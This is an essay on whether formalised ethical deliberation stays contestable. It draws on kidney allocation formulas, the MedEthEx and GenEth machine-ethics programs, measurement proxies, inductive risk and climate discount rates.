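# Can ethical deliberation remain contestable once it is formalised? Hidden assumptions, measurement and practical judgement in machine ethics

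## What does it mean to formalise ethical deliberation, and when is it contestable?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build computer systems that make moral judgements or help people to make them. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the term in 1987. Deliberation is weighing reasons, alone or with others, to decide what to do. Machine ethics formalises it by restating the reasoning in symbols, numbers or trained parameters so that a procedure can carry it out. When people deliberate aloud, someone can dispute a fact, raise a consideration the others missed, or ask why this group gets to decide. A judgement is contestable if it stays open to challenge and can be changed when the challenge is good. Philosophers and engineers disagree about how contestable judgements remain once a procedure does the weighing.

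### A committee and a formula

People have allocated treatment for kidney failure both by discussion and by formula. In the summer of 1961, seven citizens of Seattle began to decide who would get a place on the artificial kidney, a machine that cleaned the blood of patients who would die without it. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) reconstructed one of their meetings from members' memories for LIFE magazine. They had five candidates for two places. The minister wondered how to compare a family of two children with a family of six. The surgeon took one man's church work as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than a widow with six, and the surgeon asked how anyone could be sure of that. After an hour and a half,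 they chose an aircraft worker with six children and John Myers, a small-business owner with three.

Rules had already excluded some candidates. The doctors had urged the committee to reject everyone over 45 and all children, and the members had agreed to consider only residents of Washington State, a restriction one of them admitted was arbitrary. The residency rule excluded a doctor's wife who lived in a neighbouring state before anyone considered her case.

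Today the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national policy for donated organs in the United States, matches kidneys to patients by computer, and part of the match depends on a survival score. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the whole calculation. For a candidate without diabetes it comes to this:

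Raw score = 0.047 × (years of age over 25) + 0.398 (if the candidate has had an organ transplant before) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.130 (if the candidate has not started dialysis)

Diabetes adds 1.262 to the score and changes the other terms. Statisticians fitted these numbers to records of how long past recipients lived, so a lower score means a longer expected life with the new kidney. The network converts the raw score into a percentile of the waiting list, and candidates in the best fifth get priority for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. The network does not use the score for other kidneys. Waiting time, immune matching and other points determine the order within each group.

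Myers was 37 and new to dialysis, and Alexander mentions no diabetes or earlier transplant. His raw score would be 0.047 × 12 + 0.130, or 0.694. In one of the network's worked examples, a raw score of 0.967 is at the 9th percentile, so Myers's lower score would easily have put him in the best fifth. His three children and his church work would not have affected his score.

The committee's members argued about families, character and service to society, whereas the formula estimates survival. The change of form also matters, because the considerations and their weights are now fixed before any candidate appears. For every candidate without diabetes, a previous transplant counts for as much as eight and a half years of age. The calculation has no place for the surgeon's question to the labour leader, so anyone who wants to ask it must take it to the people who maintain the formula. Candidates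 also gained a way to check the result, since anyone with a calculator can check a raw EPTS score. The Seattle members had kept their names secret and never met the patients, so nobody could answer the remark about church work.

### Kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* offers a vocabulary for asking whether the kidney calculation is an ethical machine. An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects and no more, like a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design, like a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information across a variety of situations, work out what to do, and reach a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such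 as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

On this scheme, the kidney calculation is implicit because people did the moral arguing and the software applies the result. In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) conceded that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The distinction still matters for contestability, because a challenge to an implicit agent has to go to its designers, while an explicit agent might give its own reasons. Moor thought those reasons were the best test of a machine's ethical competence, since people disagree too much about verdicts for simply comparing the machine's with theirs to settle the question.

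Developers have tried several ways to build explicit agents. One is to write down principles, or a quantity to maximise, and check each action against them. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 seminar, says an advantage of this approach is that engineers can sometimes prove the reasoning works as they intended, but it acknowledges that nobody has a complete formalisation of common-sense morality. Another way is to train a model on people's votes about cases (including votes on which kidney patient should come first) or on texts that contain moral judgements. This needs no finished theory, but the trained system may be unable to explain its choices. Other researchers represent the dispute as an argumentation framework, a graph of arguments and the attacks between them, and a program computes which arguments are acceptable. Language model developers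 write norms in ordinary prose and train or instruct the model to apply them.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that taking votes moves the moral choices into the design of the vote rather than leaving them to the public. Somebody still has to decide who counts as a voter, how to elicit the judgements and how to combine them. Each of these is a moral decision that can be hidden in a trained model.

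### What keeps deliberation open

In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art, democracy and social justice. To apply such a concept to something is to praise it. The concept has several parts, people rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change how they use it. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends that use with reasons. Gallie held that these disputes are rational even though no general method will end them.

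Fairness in kidney allocation fits the description. *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023) contains a talk by David Robinson, who wrote a book on how the US system changed. Robinson described a debate that ran from about 2004 to 2014 over how far to give every patient an equal chance and how far to maximise the years of life that the kidneys yield. A formula has to fix one answer, because a donated kidney keeps for a day or so and the argument can run for decades. Gallie's account allows this, but it implies that the answer stays provisional and that someone who rejects it need not have misunderstood the word "fair". Critics have doubted whether the rivals in such disputes always share one concept, since they may have two and be talking past each other. Gallie replied that they trace their uses back to a common exemplar, which is easier to show for some concepts than for others. Here it is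 enough to make the weaker claim that informed people continue to disagree about fairness and have reasons for doing so.

Gallie explains why the argument continues, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to say what would make it fair. In the discourse ethics he developed in the 1980s, anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and voice their attitudes, wishes and needs. No coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, may stop them. A norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in such a discussion.

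Seattle fails this test badly because the patients were absent. A meeting that Robinson described, held in a Dallas airport hotel in February 2007, comes closer to passing. Surgeons, nurses and data scientists met with transplant recipients and living donors to discuss a plan that would have allocated kidneys to maximise the years of life gained. Charts showed everyone that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by roughly half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the meeting that he had looked after himself for decades and that the plan would punish him for not having needed a kidney sooner.

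The standard objection to Habermas is that his ideal ignores power. Michel Foucault's work suggests that power shapes what passes for knowledge before anybody speaks, and the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that a preference for calm, orderly argument favours people whose schooling taught them to talk that way. Robinson made a more practical point about the kidney meetings. Taking part is a burden, and the transplant community did not do particularly well at helping people with little time or money to attend. Habermas's defenders answer that critics need the ideal as a standard for judging how power has distorted a discussion. That is a fair defence of the ideal, but it did not help patients who could not get to Dallas. When deliberation is formalised, the worry about power applies specifically to whoever controls the model, because they also control which objections can change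 it.

### Four levels of contestation

A challenge may target a model's verdict, its weights and rules, the considerations it can express, or the authority of those who built and use it. A candidate challenges the verdict when she disputes her place in one ranking, for example because her clinic never verified the date she began dialysis. Under the network's rules, the system then treats her as outside the best fifth and gives her no waiting-time points for dialysis before she joined the list. She can accept the whole policy and still be right that her ranking is wrong. If the clinic supplies the date, her score updates automatically.

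Grawe objected to how much age counted, not to the accuracy of his recorded age. Objections like his helped to defeat the life-years plan. Its successor raised legal problems under the Age Discrimination Act, and the compromise that took effect in 2014 still used age to help match the longest-lasting kidneys but left each age group's overall chances much as they had been. The network has since worked on a points system that would make such choices more explicit by giving each attribute a weight, which OPTN defines as the attribute's relative importance to the overall goal of allocation. A critic could point to a particular weight and propose another. The project went on hold in July 2025, according to a committee summary from OPTN (2025).

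Suppose a woman of 58 looks after a disabled brother and thinks that this should count. Caregiving is not on the list of factors, so she has no weight to dispute. The omission may well be deliberate and defensible, since counting dependants would lower childless patients' ranking and bring back the kind of guesswork about remarriage and character that went on in Seattle. For the list to be contestable, a body with the power to change it must hear her case and answer it, even if it decides against her. Such lists do change. A companion index of donor kidney quality used to rate kidneys from Black donors as less suitable. The American Kidney Fund reported that the network's Minority Affairs Committee proposed removing donor race, and *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026), a study of the first year under the new index, dates the removal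 to October 2024.

Someone could also accept the factors and the weights but deny that the hospital, or the network behind it, has any right to decide by formula. Moor separates the right to decide from competence. In Moor's example, a robot may know best what a person should have for her next meal, but she may still justifiably prefer to choose for herself. Authority over kidney allocation is also layered. Robinson noted that after years of public argument had settled some of the moral questions, a court settled other important ones in a few days.

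Weights and vocabulary have close counterparts in formal work. Fisher and colleagues describe a scheme by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that represents a large class of moral theories with two parameters. The first is which properties of the options matter in a given context, and the second is which sets of properties are better than others. A dispute about caregiving concerns the first parameter and a dispute about age concerns the second. Separating them is a serious point in favour of formalisation, since the Seattle members could slide from one kind of disagreement to the other without noticing. Fisher and colleagues also caution that rival theories can agree on every verdict but differ about why, so a model may reach the right answers for reasons its critics reject. Neither parameter represents the right to decide, so anyone who wants to contest that right has to go outside the model,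 to a court, a regulator or a legislature.

A system can be open to challenge at one level and closed at another. Patients and surgeons fought over age for ten years, but the boundaries of the allocation zones were not open to debate, even though two patients in the same condition could have chances that differed several times over because they lived in different states. Robinson found that the voluminous records of the debate scarcely mention geography. The debate also did not cover who gets onto the list, and hospitals still apply different criteria, as ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026) explains. A committee inside the network could get race removed from an index, but patients rarely learn where they are on the list, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported, so they are poorly placed to dispute their ranking, however good the committees are.

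### Explanation, accuracy and override

An explanation of a decision may not give a person grounds to contest it. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed a result. A kidney candidate just outside the best fifth might learn that she would have been inside it if she were three years younger, which could be true and still give her no grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from contestability, which they define as information sufficient for demanding that a past decision be revoked. They find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods show at best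 that a model errs somewhere near the person's case. To overturn the decision itself, she needs evidence that equally well-supported models give different results for her, that the data about her are false, or that facts the model left out would reverse the result.

All of that evidence is for holding decision makers to their own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute the standards too, but deliberately set such disputes aside. Their account therefore helps the candidate with the missing dialysis date but not Grawe or the caregiver. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) emphasises procedure. Its practical test requires that an affected person can see how to bring a challenge, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy; the explanation is useless without the other three.

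Better prediction would not have helped Grawe either. On a scale of predictive performance where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the survival score reaches 0.69, and a model with every available factor reaches only about 0.72. OPTN acknowledges in its guide that the score separates patients at opposite extremes better than two similar ones, so a candidate near the cut-off could dispute their score. But Grawe took the forecasts as correct. Younger recipients do gain more years on average, and he thought it unfair to allocate kidneys on that basis. Huang and Grote make a related distinction between a model's reliability, which experts have to establish from its overall track record, and the single decision that a person contests.

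Letting staff overrule a formula gives them discretion but does not give patients standing to contest the decision. In US kidney allocation, staff who place donated organs can depart from the computer's ranking and give a kidney to someone further down. According to OPTN's page *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, this generally breaks policy and deprives patients of an organ to which the system had matched them. It happened to 4,595 kidneys in 2024, according to *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026). Some of these departures may save a kidney that would otherwise go to waste. But the median point at which staff abandoned the ranking had moved from the 393rd place to the 28th, which suggests that they often did so before a kidney had proved hard to place. Patients can look up the formula that ranks them, but if staff skip them, they may never find out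 that there was a decision to dispute.

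## How do value judgements come to look like technical facts?

Unlike the kidney formula, a program that resolves ethical dilemmas has no survival records to supply its weights. These weights must come from someone's moral judgement, but inside the program they look like any other numbers. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built two programs of this kind, MedEthEx and GenEth, and published enough detail for a reader to trace a judgement from the ethicist who made it to the rule the computer applies.

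### Four refusals and a rule

The Andersons had to choose an ethical theory before they could score anything. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an early program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A user picked from a menu how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person and how likely that was. Jeremy turned the answers into numbers (2 to −2 for pleasure, and 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for likelihood), multiplied them for each person, and recommended the action with the highest total. A theory that only adds up pleasure can permit killing one person to save five, so the team came to prefer the approach of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure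 for telling which duty is stronger, so the team designed MedEthEx to learn one from examples. Utilitarian critics replied that this approach takes for granted the exceptions that Ross's theory allows and utilitarians dispute.

*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, sets out several other ways to handle the choice of ethical theory. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu pick a theory and then automate it. Vivek Nallur would have the machine apply whichever principle the people immediately affected prefer, which leaves the designer to decide who those people are.

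MedEthEx handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The team scored both actions against three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. They left out the textbook's fourth principle, justice. Under their definition of autonomy, a refusal is not fully autonomous if a lack of money constrains it. A woman who turns down a drug because she cannot afford it therefore counts as someone whose mind the worker may need to change, and the program has no way to represent the price as unfair.

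The scale runs from −2, a serious violation of a duty, to +2, its fullest satisfaction. Autonomy takes only three of the five values. Trying again always scores −1, accepting a refusal that is less than fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2. The team trained the program on four cases. The table shows the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, so a positive number favours trying again.

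| Patient's refusal | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, on long-standing religious grounds | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
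| Simple surgery for a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team said reflected a general consensus. But the verdicts depend on an earlier judgement about autonomy. The team treated the religious man's refusal as his own and the other man's resignation as a symptom of depression. Anyone who uses MedEthEx has to make a similar judgement about a real patient before the program can compute anything.

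The program learned its rule by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule true of every positive example and false of every negative one. Each training case supplied a positive example and, with the two actions swapped, a negative one. In the rule that MedEthEx learned, one action is preferable to another if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is better on autonomy by at least 3.
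- It is better on avoiding harm by at least 1, and worse on autonomy by no more than 2.
- It is better on doing good by at least 3, and worse on autonomy by no more than 2.
- It is worse on avoiding harm by no more than 1, on doing good by no more than 3, and on autonomy by no more than 1.

Under the program's rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because harm and benefit each have three levels and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. Four cases were enough to determine the answer in all 18. The antibiotic case alone determines the answer in the nine where the refusal is fully autonomous, so a reader who disagrees with the judgement about that one man disagrees with half of the program's answers.

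Anderson and colleagues say they used logical conditions because simple weights cannot capture how the duties relate. This is true on their scale. The chemotherapy verdict requires the combined weight of harm and benefit to exceed the weight of autonomy, while the antibiotic verdict requires three times the weight of autonomy to exceed four times that combined weight. No positive weights can satisfy both. But this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 2 for harm, 1 for benefit and 1.5 for autonomy would give the same verdicts in all 18 cases. A critic who saw only those weights would conclude that the designers cared more about harm than about autonomy, although no harm in this model can override a fully autonomous refusal.

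### The test with ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other dilemmas. The program starts with no duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, scores them and says which action is right. The program then infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. In the main example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. The ethicist named five features: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. From six cases, the program inferred a rule with five alternative conditions. The rule has the car take over from a driver who is speeding for no good reason, but not from one who is speeding to a hospital.

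The scores in two of the cases are odd. In one, a lone driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, and the two actions differ by 4 on preventing harm to people. In the other, a driver is about to hit a pedestrian and has not braked, but the actions differ by only 2. Few people would think the danger to the pedestrian is half as serious as the danger in the first case. The rule needs a difference of only 1, so the car takes over in both cases and the problem doesn't show in the verdicts. It would matter if an engineer later reused the scores to rank emergencies.

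To evaluate the learned principles, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions came from the system's training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

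The test compared only verdicts. Nobody asked the ethicists whether the features were the right ones or the scores sensible, and nobody asked patients or drivers at all. The Andersons expected that rewording the questions to highlight the ethical features involved would increase agreement. It might well, but partly by leading the ethicists to describe each case in the program's terms. Disagreement was greatest over refused treatment, the dilemma for which the team had built MedEthEx. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. This limit is sensible, but it makes the choice of ethicists very important.

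### Where values enter a model

Ordinary software contains similar choices. In *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) sort the ones that outsiders tend to miss into three kinds. Heuristic models are simplifications that researchers adopt because the mathematics would otherwise be too hard to solve. Assumptions are statements that researchers believe but have not proved. Parameters are numbers that somebody must set before the method will run. Judson and Feigenbaum describe a "pretense of formalism", in which mathematical notation makes a choice with a social basis look like something true or false.

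Their main example is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau added random noise to its published statistics so that nobody could work out what a particular person had answered. A parameter called epsilon sets how much privacy to give up for accuracy, and the Bureau chose 19.61. Lawsuits and a long public argument followed. Many critics accepted that protecting privacy makes the statistics somewhat less accurate, but thought the Bureau had given up too much accuracy for too little privacy. No calculation can show that 19.61 is correct, because the right value depends on how much people care about privacy and accuracy.

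Values can enter a model of any kind at seven points:

- The variables settle what can count, and the list of options settles what anyone can recommend. MedEthEx cannot advise a doctor to find out why the patient refused.
- A proxy replaces something that nobody can observe. The makers of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so a false arrest counts and an undetected crime does not.
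- Weights fix how much of one consideration makes up for another.
- Aggregation combines scores or people. Jeremy added up pleasure across everyone, so many small gains could outweigh one person's ruin. A later medical adviser, the subject of *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, starts from the same textbook as MedEthEx but combines the considerations in a network of causal links.
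- A threshold turns a score into a decision.
- Error costs express how much worse one kind of mistake is than another.
- Defaults apply where evidence is missing. One widely used model for rating American teachers treats each of them as average until their pupils' test scores show otherwise. MedEthEx extends its rule to untested cases until someone produces a counterexample.

Britain's Universal Credit system shows how much damage a small default can do. It calculated a claimant's monthly income over a rolling period that began when the person applied. A claimant who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Human Rights Watch uncovered the problem. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) suggest that it would have been found earlier with a simple check of whether the measured income changes when the start date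 is moved.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Jacobs and Wallach take their method from the social sciences, where researchers often study things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach call such a thing a construct. Operationalisation is the choice of something observable to stand for it. They argue that many unfair results come from a mismatch between the construct and its observable stand-in.

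The best-known mismatch comes from American health care, where hospitals use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one widely used product. Its designers chose the cost of a patient's future care as their measure of health need. But Black patients had less access to care than equally sick White patients, so less money went on treating them and the software gave them lower scores. Among patients in the top 3% of scores, whom the hospital in the study automatically put forward, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help, and correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

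The usual test of a predictive model would not have caught this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Its designers had set it the wrong task. Jacobs and Wallach propose tests of the task itself. Content validity concerns whether the measure captures the construct and nothing else, and cost fails because it also reflects access to care. Discriminant validity concerns whether the measure tracks something it should not, and here the scores tracked race in the opposite direction from what the country's health disparities would suggest. Predictive validity concerns whether the measure correlates with related facts that the model left out, and Black and White patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies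 such tests to a newer area related to machine ethics, the use of language models as judges.

The findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, although Obermeyer and colleagues describe the product as typical of its industry. A better target may not be enough, because the choice of risk factors also affects which patients the software finds, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows using the same case.

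Using cost to measure need is easy to confuse with a second failing, the hospitals' assumption that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most from the programme. Anyone can accept that cost is a bad measure of need, whatever their politics. But the assumption about benefit may also be false, and if it is, someone has to choose between helping the sickest and helping those who would gain most. More accurate data on illness would not settle that choice. Jacobs and Wallach make the same distinction between disputes over how to measure an agreed idea and disputes over the idea itself. They want people to argue about the second kind openly, as a matter of values, because mathematics makes it harder for those affected to take part.

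### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

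Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs the hospital's programme, *M* the badness of missing someone who needs it and *W* the badness of wasting a place on someone who does not. Enrolling the patient is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). A hospital that thinks a missed patient is nine times as bad as a wasted place should therefore enrol anyone whose probability is above 10%, while one that thinks the errors are equally bad should use a threshold of 50%, even if both use the same model and records. A developer who trains the software to make as few errors as possible, without considering how bad each kind is, has treated them as equally bad.

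Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for software, because it separates the forecast from the threshold and lets a hospital board set the threshold in public. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability also means accepting something on incomplete evidence. Heather Douglas strengthened the objection in 2000 with studies of the chemical dioxin, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour makes a false alarm more likely, while not counting it makes a missed danger more likely, so the consequences of each error bear on how the slides are classified, before anybody calculates a probability. In later work, Douglas argued that values may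 help to decide how much evidence is enough but may not take the place of evidence.

Jeffrey's division of labour therefore only partly works. A hospital board can choose the threshold, but whoever decided which diagnoses to record and how to handle doubtful ones has already affected every probability the board sees.

### A price for the distant future

Economists who compare present costs with future harms usually discount the harms. A harm of 1,000,000 that will occur in 100 years has a present value of 1,000,000 / (1 + *r*)^100, where *r* is the annual discount rate. At a rate of 1.4%, the present value is about 249,000, which is 53 times the value of about 4,700 at 5.5%. Nicholas Stern used a rate close to 1.4% in a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, and the American economist William Nordhaus worked with rates of about 5.5%. Much of their disagreement about how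 fast to cut emissions came from this difference in rates.

The rate looks like something an economist could go out and measure. In the standard formula it has three parts:

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, which is a forecast. The term *δ* is the rate at which a person's welfare counts for less only because it comes later. The term *η* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and so how much it matters that our descendants may be better off than we are. Stern's figures were roughly 0.1 + 1 × 1.3, and Nordhaus's were 1.5 + 2 × 2. They differed a little about growth and much more about *δ* and *η*.

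Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them, and kept *δ* just above zero to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. Nordhaus preferred figures that reproduce the returns people get on investments. He argued that a government that accepts a lower return on climate policy than it could get elsewhere may leave future people poorer than they need be. This argument is serious, but it is also a moral one, because it uses what savers and investors do today as a guide to what we owe people who are not yet born and cannot trade in any market.

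### Shortcuts that a computer has to take

Some values enter because the full calculation is impossible. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. If you rate each ingredient separately and take all the good ones, you finish quickly but may end up with ingredients that clash, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, you have to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 of them, which would take 34 years at one per second. A computer checking a billion combinations per second would finish in about a second, but each new ingredient doubles the work, so 60 ingredients would take it about 36 years.

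A health service has the same problem when it decides what to fund. A screening programme is worth little without a clinic to treat the diseases it finds. If officials rate each service separately, they will tend to undervalue those that work only together. They may have chosen this method because it was fast, but it leaves patients who need several services at once worse off.

Stenseke examined problems from three traditions in ethics: judging acts by their consequences, following duties and cultivating virtues. Most were intractable, meaning roughly that the work grows too fast for any computer as the problem gets larger. Some were undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve them in every case. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Part of the argument rests on P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, so it is an assumption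 in Judson and Feigenbaum's sense. The results also describe the worst case, and many real decisions are small or regular enough to solve exactly. Even so, a system that must act quickly in a complicated situation will have to approximate, as people do, and somebody has to decide what it may ignore.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a formal account of that decision. It represents a moral situation as a network whose nodes are the people or other beings that matter and whose links show who affects whom. A reasoner with limited resources can save effort by merging nodes or by looking fewer steps ahead, but everyone in a merged group must then receive the same treatment. Suppose a care programme has enough computing power to model either 200 patients individually for one year or ten groups of patients for ten years. The individual model will miss harms that take longer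 than a year to appear, while the group model will treat an unusual patient like the rest of her group. The limit on computing power forces a choice between these options but does not determine which failure is worse.

Kanwal and colleagues say they argue for no particular moral values. Yet their definition of ideal moral value, the standard by which they measure every shortcut, adds up welfare over an infinite future and multiplies each step by a discount factor between 0 and 1. There is a good mathematical reason for the factor, which keeps the infinite sum finite, but it also makes welfare count for less the later it comes. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how much less later welfare should count. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year would leave about 90% of the weight on welfare a century away, and Nordhaus's 1.5% would leave about 23%. A reasoner who gave future people equal weight could lose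 marks against this standard, and the loss would look like a limit on their reasoning instead of a moral disagreement.

### The case for formalising

These criticisms were possible only because the designers formalised their reasoning. For example, the rule that MedEthEx learned can contradict itself. Suppose a woman refuses a drug partly because of something untrue she has heard, and the drug would slow her disease a little but make her remaining months much worse. Compared with accepting her refusal, trying again to change her mind is better on avoiding harm by 2, worse on doing good by 4 and worse on autonomy by 2. Under the rule, trying again is preferable because it meets the condition about harm, but accepting is also preferable because its advantage of 4 on doing good meets the condition about benefit. The 18 original cases never exposed this contradiction because in all of them the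 treatment did the patient good or made no difference. Anyone with the published conditions can find it in a few minutes, whereas a doctor with the same conflicting intuitions might go a whole career without noticing.

The American philosopher Harry Gensler built a system of formal ethics around consistency of this kind. In effect, its four main axioms require people to be consistent in their beliefs, live by their own moral judgements, judge similar cases alike, and take the necessary means to their ends. Gensler phrased them as bans on combinations. For example, a person may not judge one act wrong and an exactly similar act fine, but the axiom leaves open which judgement to give up. This makes the axiom useful to people who disagree about nearly everything else. It also limits what logic can do, because the system does not define which similarities are morally relevant.

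If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must either name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. Anderson and Anderson add that when ethicists disagree, the program can show whether they differ over the features, the degree of each feature or the relative weights. In the 2022 paper "Computational ethics", Edmond Awad and colleagues propose a larger version of this process. They would use computer models to move back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising either until the two fit together. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium and have usually attempted it without computers.

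Formal models also allow sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose spending 100,000 today would prevent 1,000,000 of harm in a century. The spending is worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.4% but not at 5.5%, and the break-even rate is about 2.3%. People who disagree about the correct rate may still agree that it is below 2.3%, and therefore that the spending is worthwhile. An official who just felt that a century was a long way off would also have used a discount rate, but nobody could have found out what it was.

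Numbers did not introduce the problem, because informal judgement has its own proxies, weights and defaults. Anderson and colleagues complain that if Ross's duties conflict and intuition decides, a person can justify almost anything by calling the convenient duty the stronger one. The Seattle committee used church work as a proxy for character and kept no weights that a rejected patient could have challenged. Doctors who choose patients for extra help by instinct may also favour the ones they see most often, and they leave no recorded target that anyone could replace. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who found the bias in the hospital software, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The hospital case partly supports him, because changing what the software predicted removed much of the disparity, but outside researchers had to find the disparity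 first.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu go further in Nallur and colleagues, arguing that it makes no sense to call a trained model unfair without an explicit definition of fairness. This claim is too strong, because people recognise unfair treatment before they can define it, and the transplant patients who opposed the life-years plan did not need a definition to do so. A definition does help when people argue about what should replace the unfair rule.

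### When disclosure is enough

Supporters of formalisation often hope that publishing a model's assumptions will make them contestable. Judson and Feigenbaum quote Rediet Abebe and colleagues, who suggest that explicit algorithms could let people "directly confront and contest the values these systems encode". Judson and Feigenbaum are less hopeful, because the values may be encoded in a parameter that few people can interpret. They compare epsilon, the privacy parameter used for the census, with the settings in a method for making search results more diverse. Those settings fix a minimum and a maximum for how many of the first results have a given property, such as showing women. A legislature could debate them much more easily than the census's epsilon of 19.61. In the simplest version of the theory, that value means that including one person's record could make some published result up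 to 300 million times more likely. This is a worst-case limit, and the real risk to any person may be tiny, so most citizens could learn almost nothing from the published number about whether to object.

Disclosure works well for the discount rate. A non-specialist can learn what the number means in five minutes, anyone with a calculator can see what a different rate would do, and the arguments for each rate are in ordinary language. Stern's critics could attack his choice of *δ* without access to his computers.

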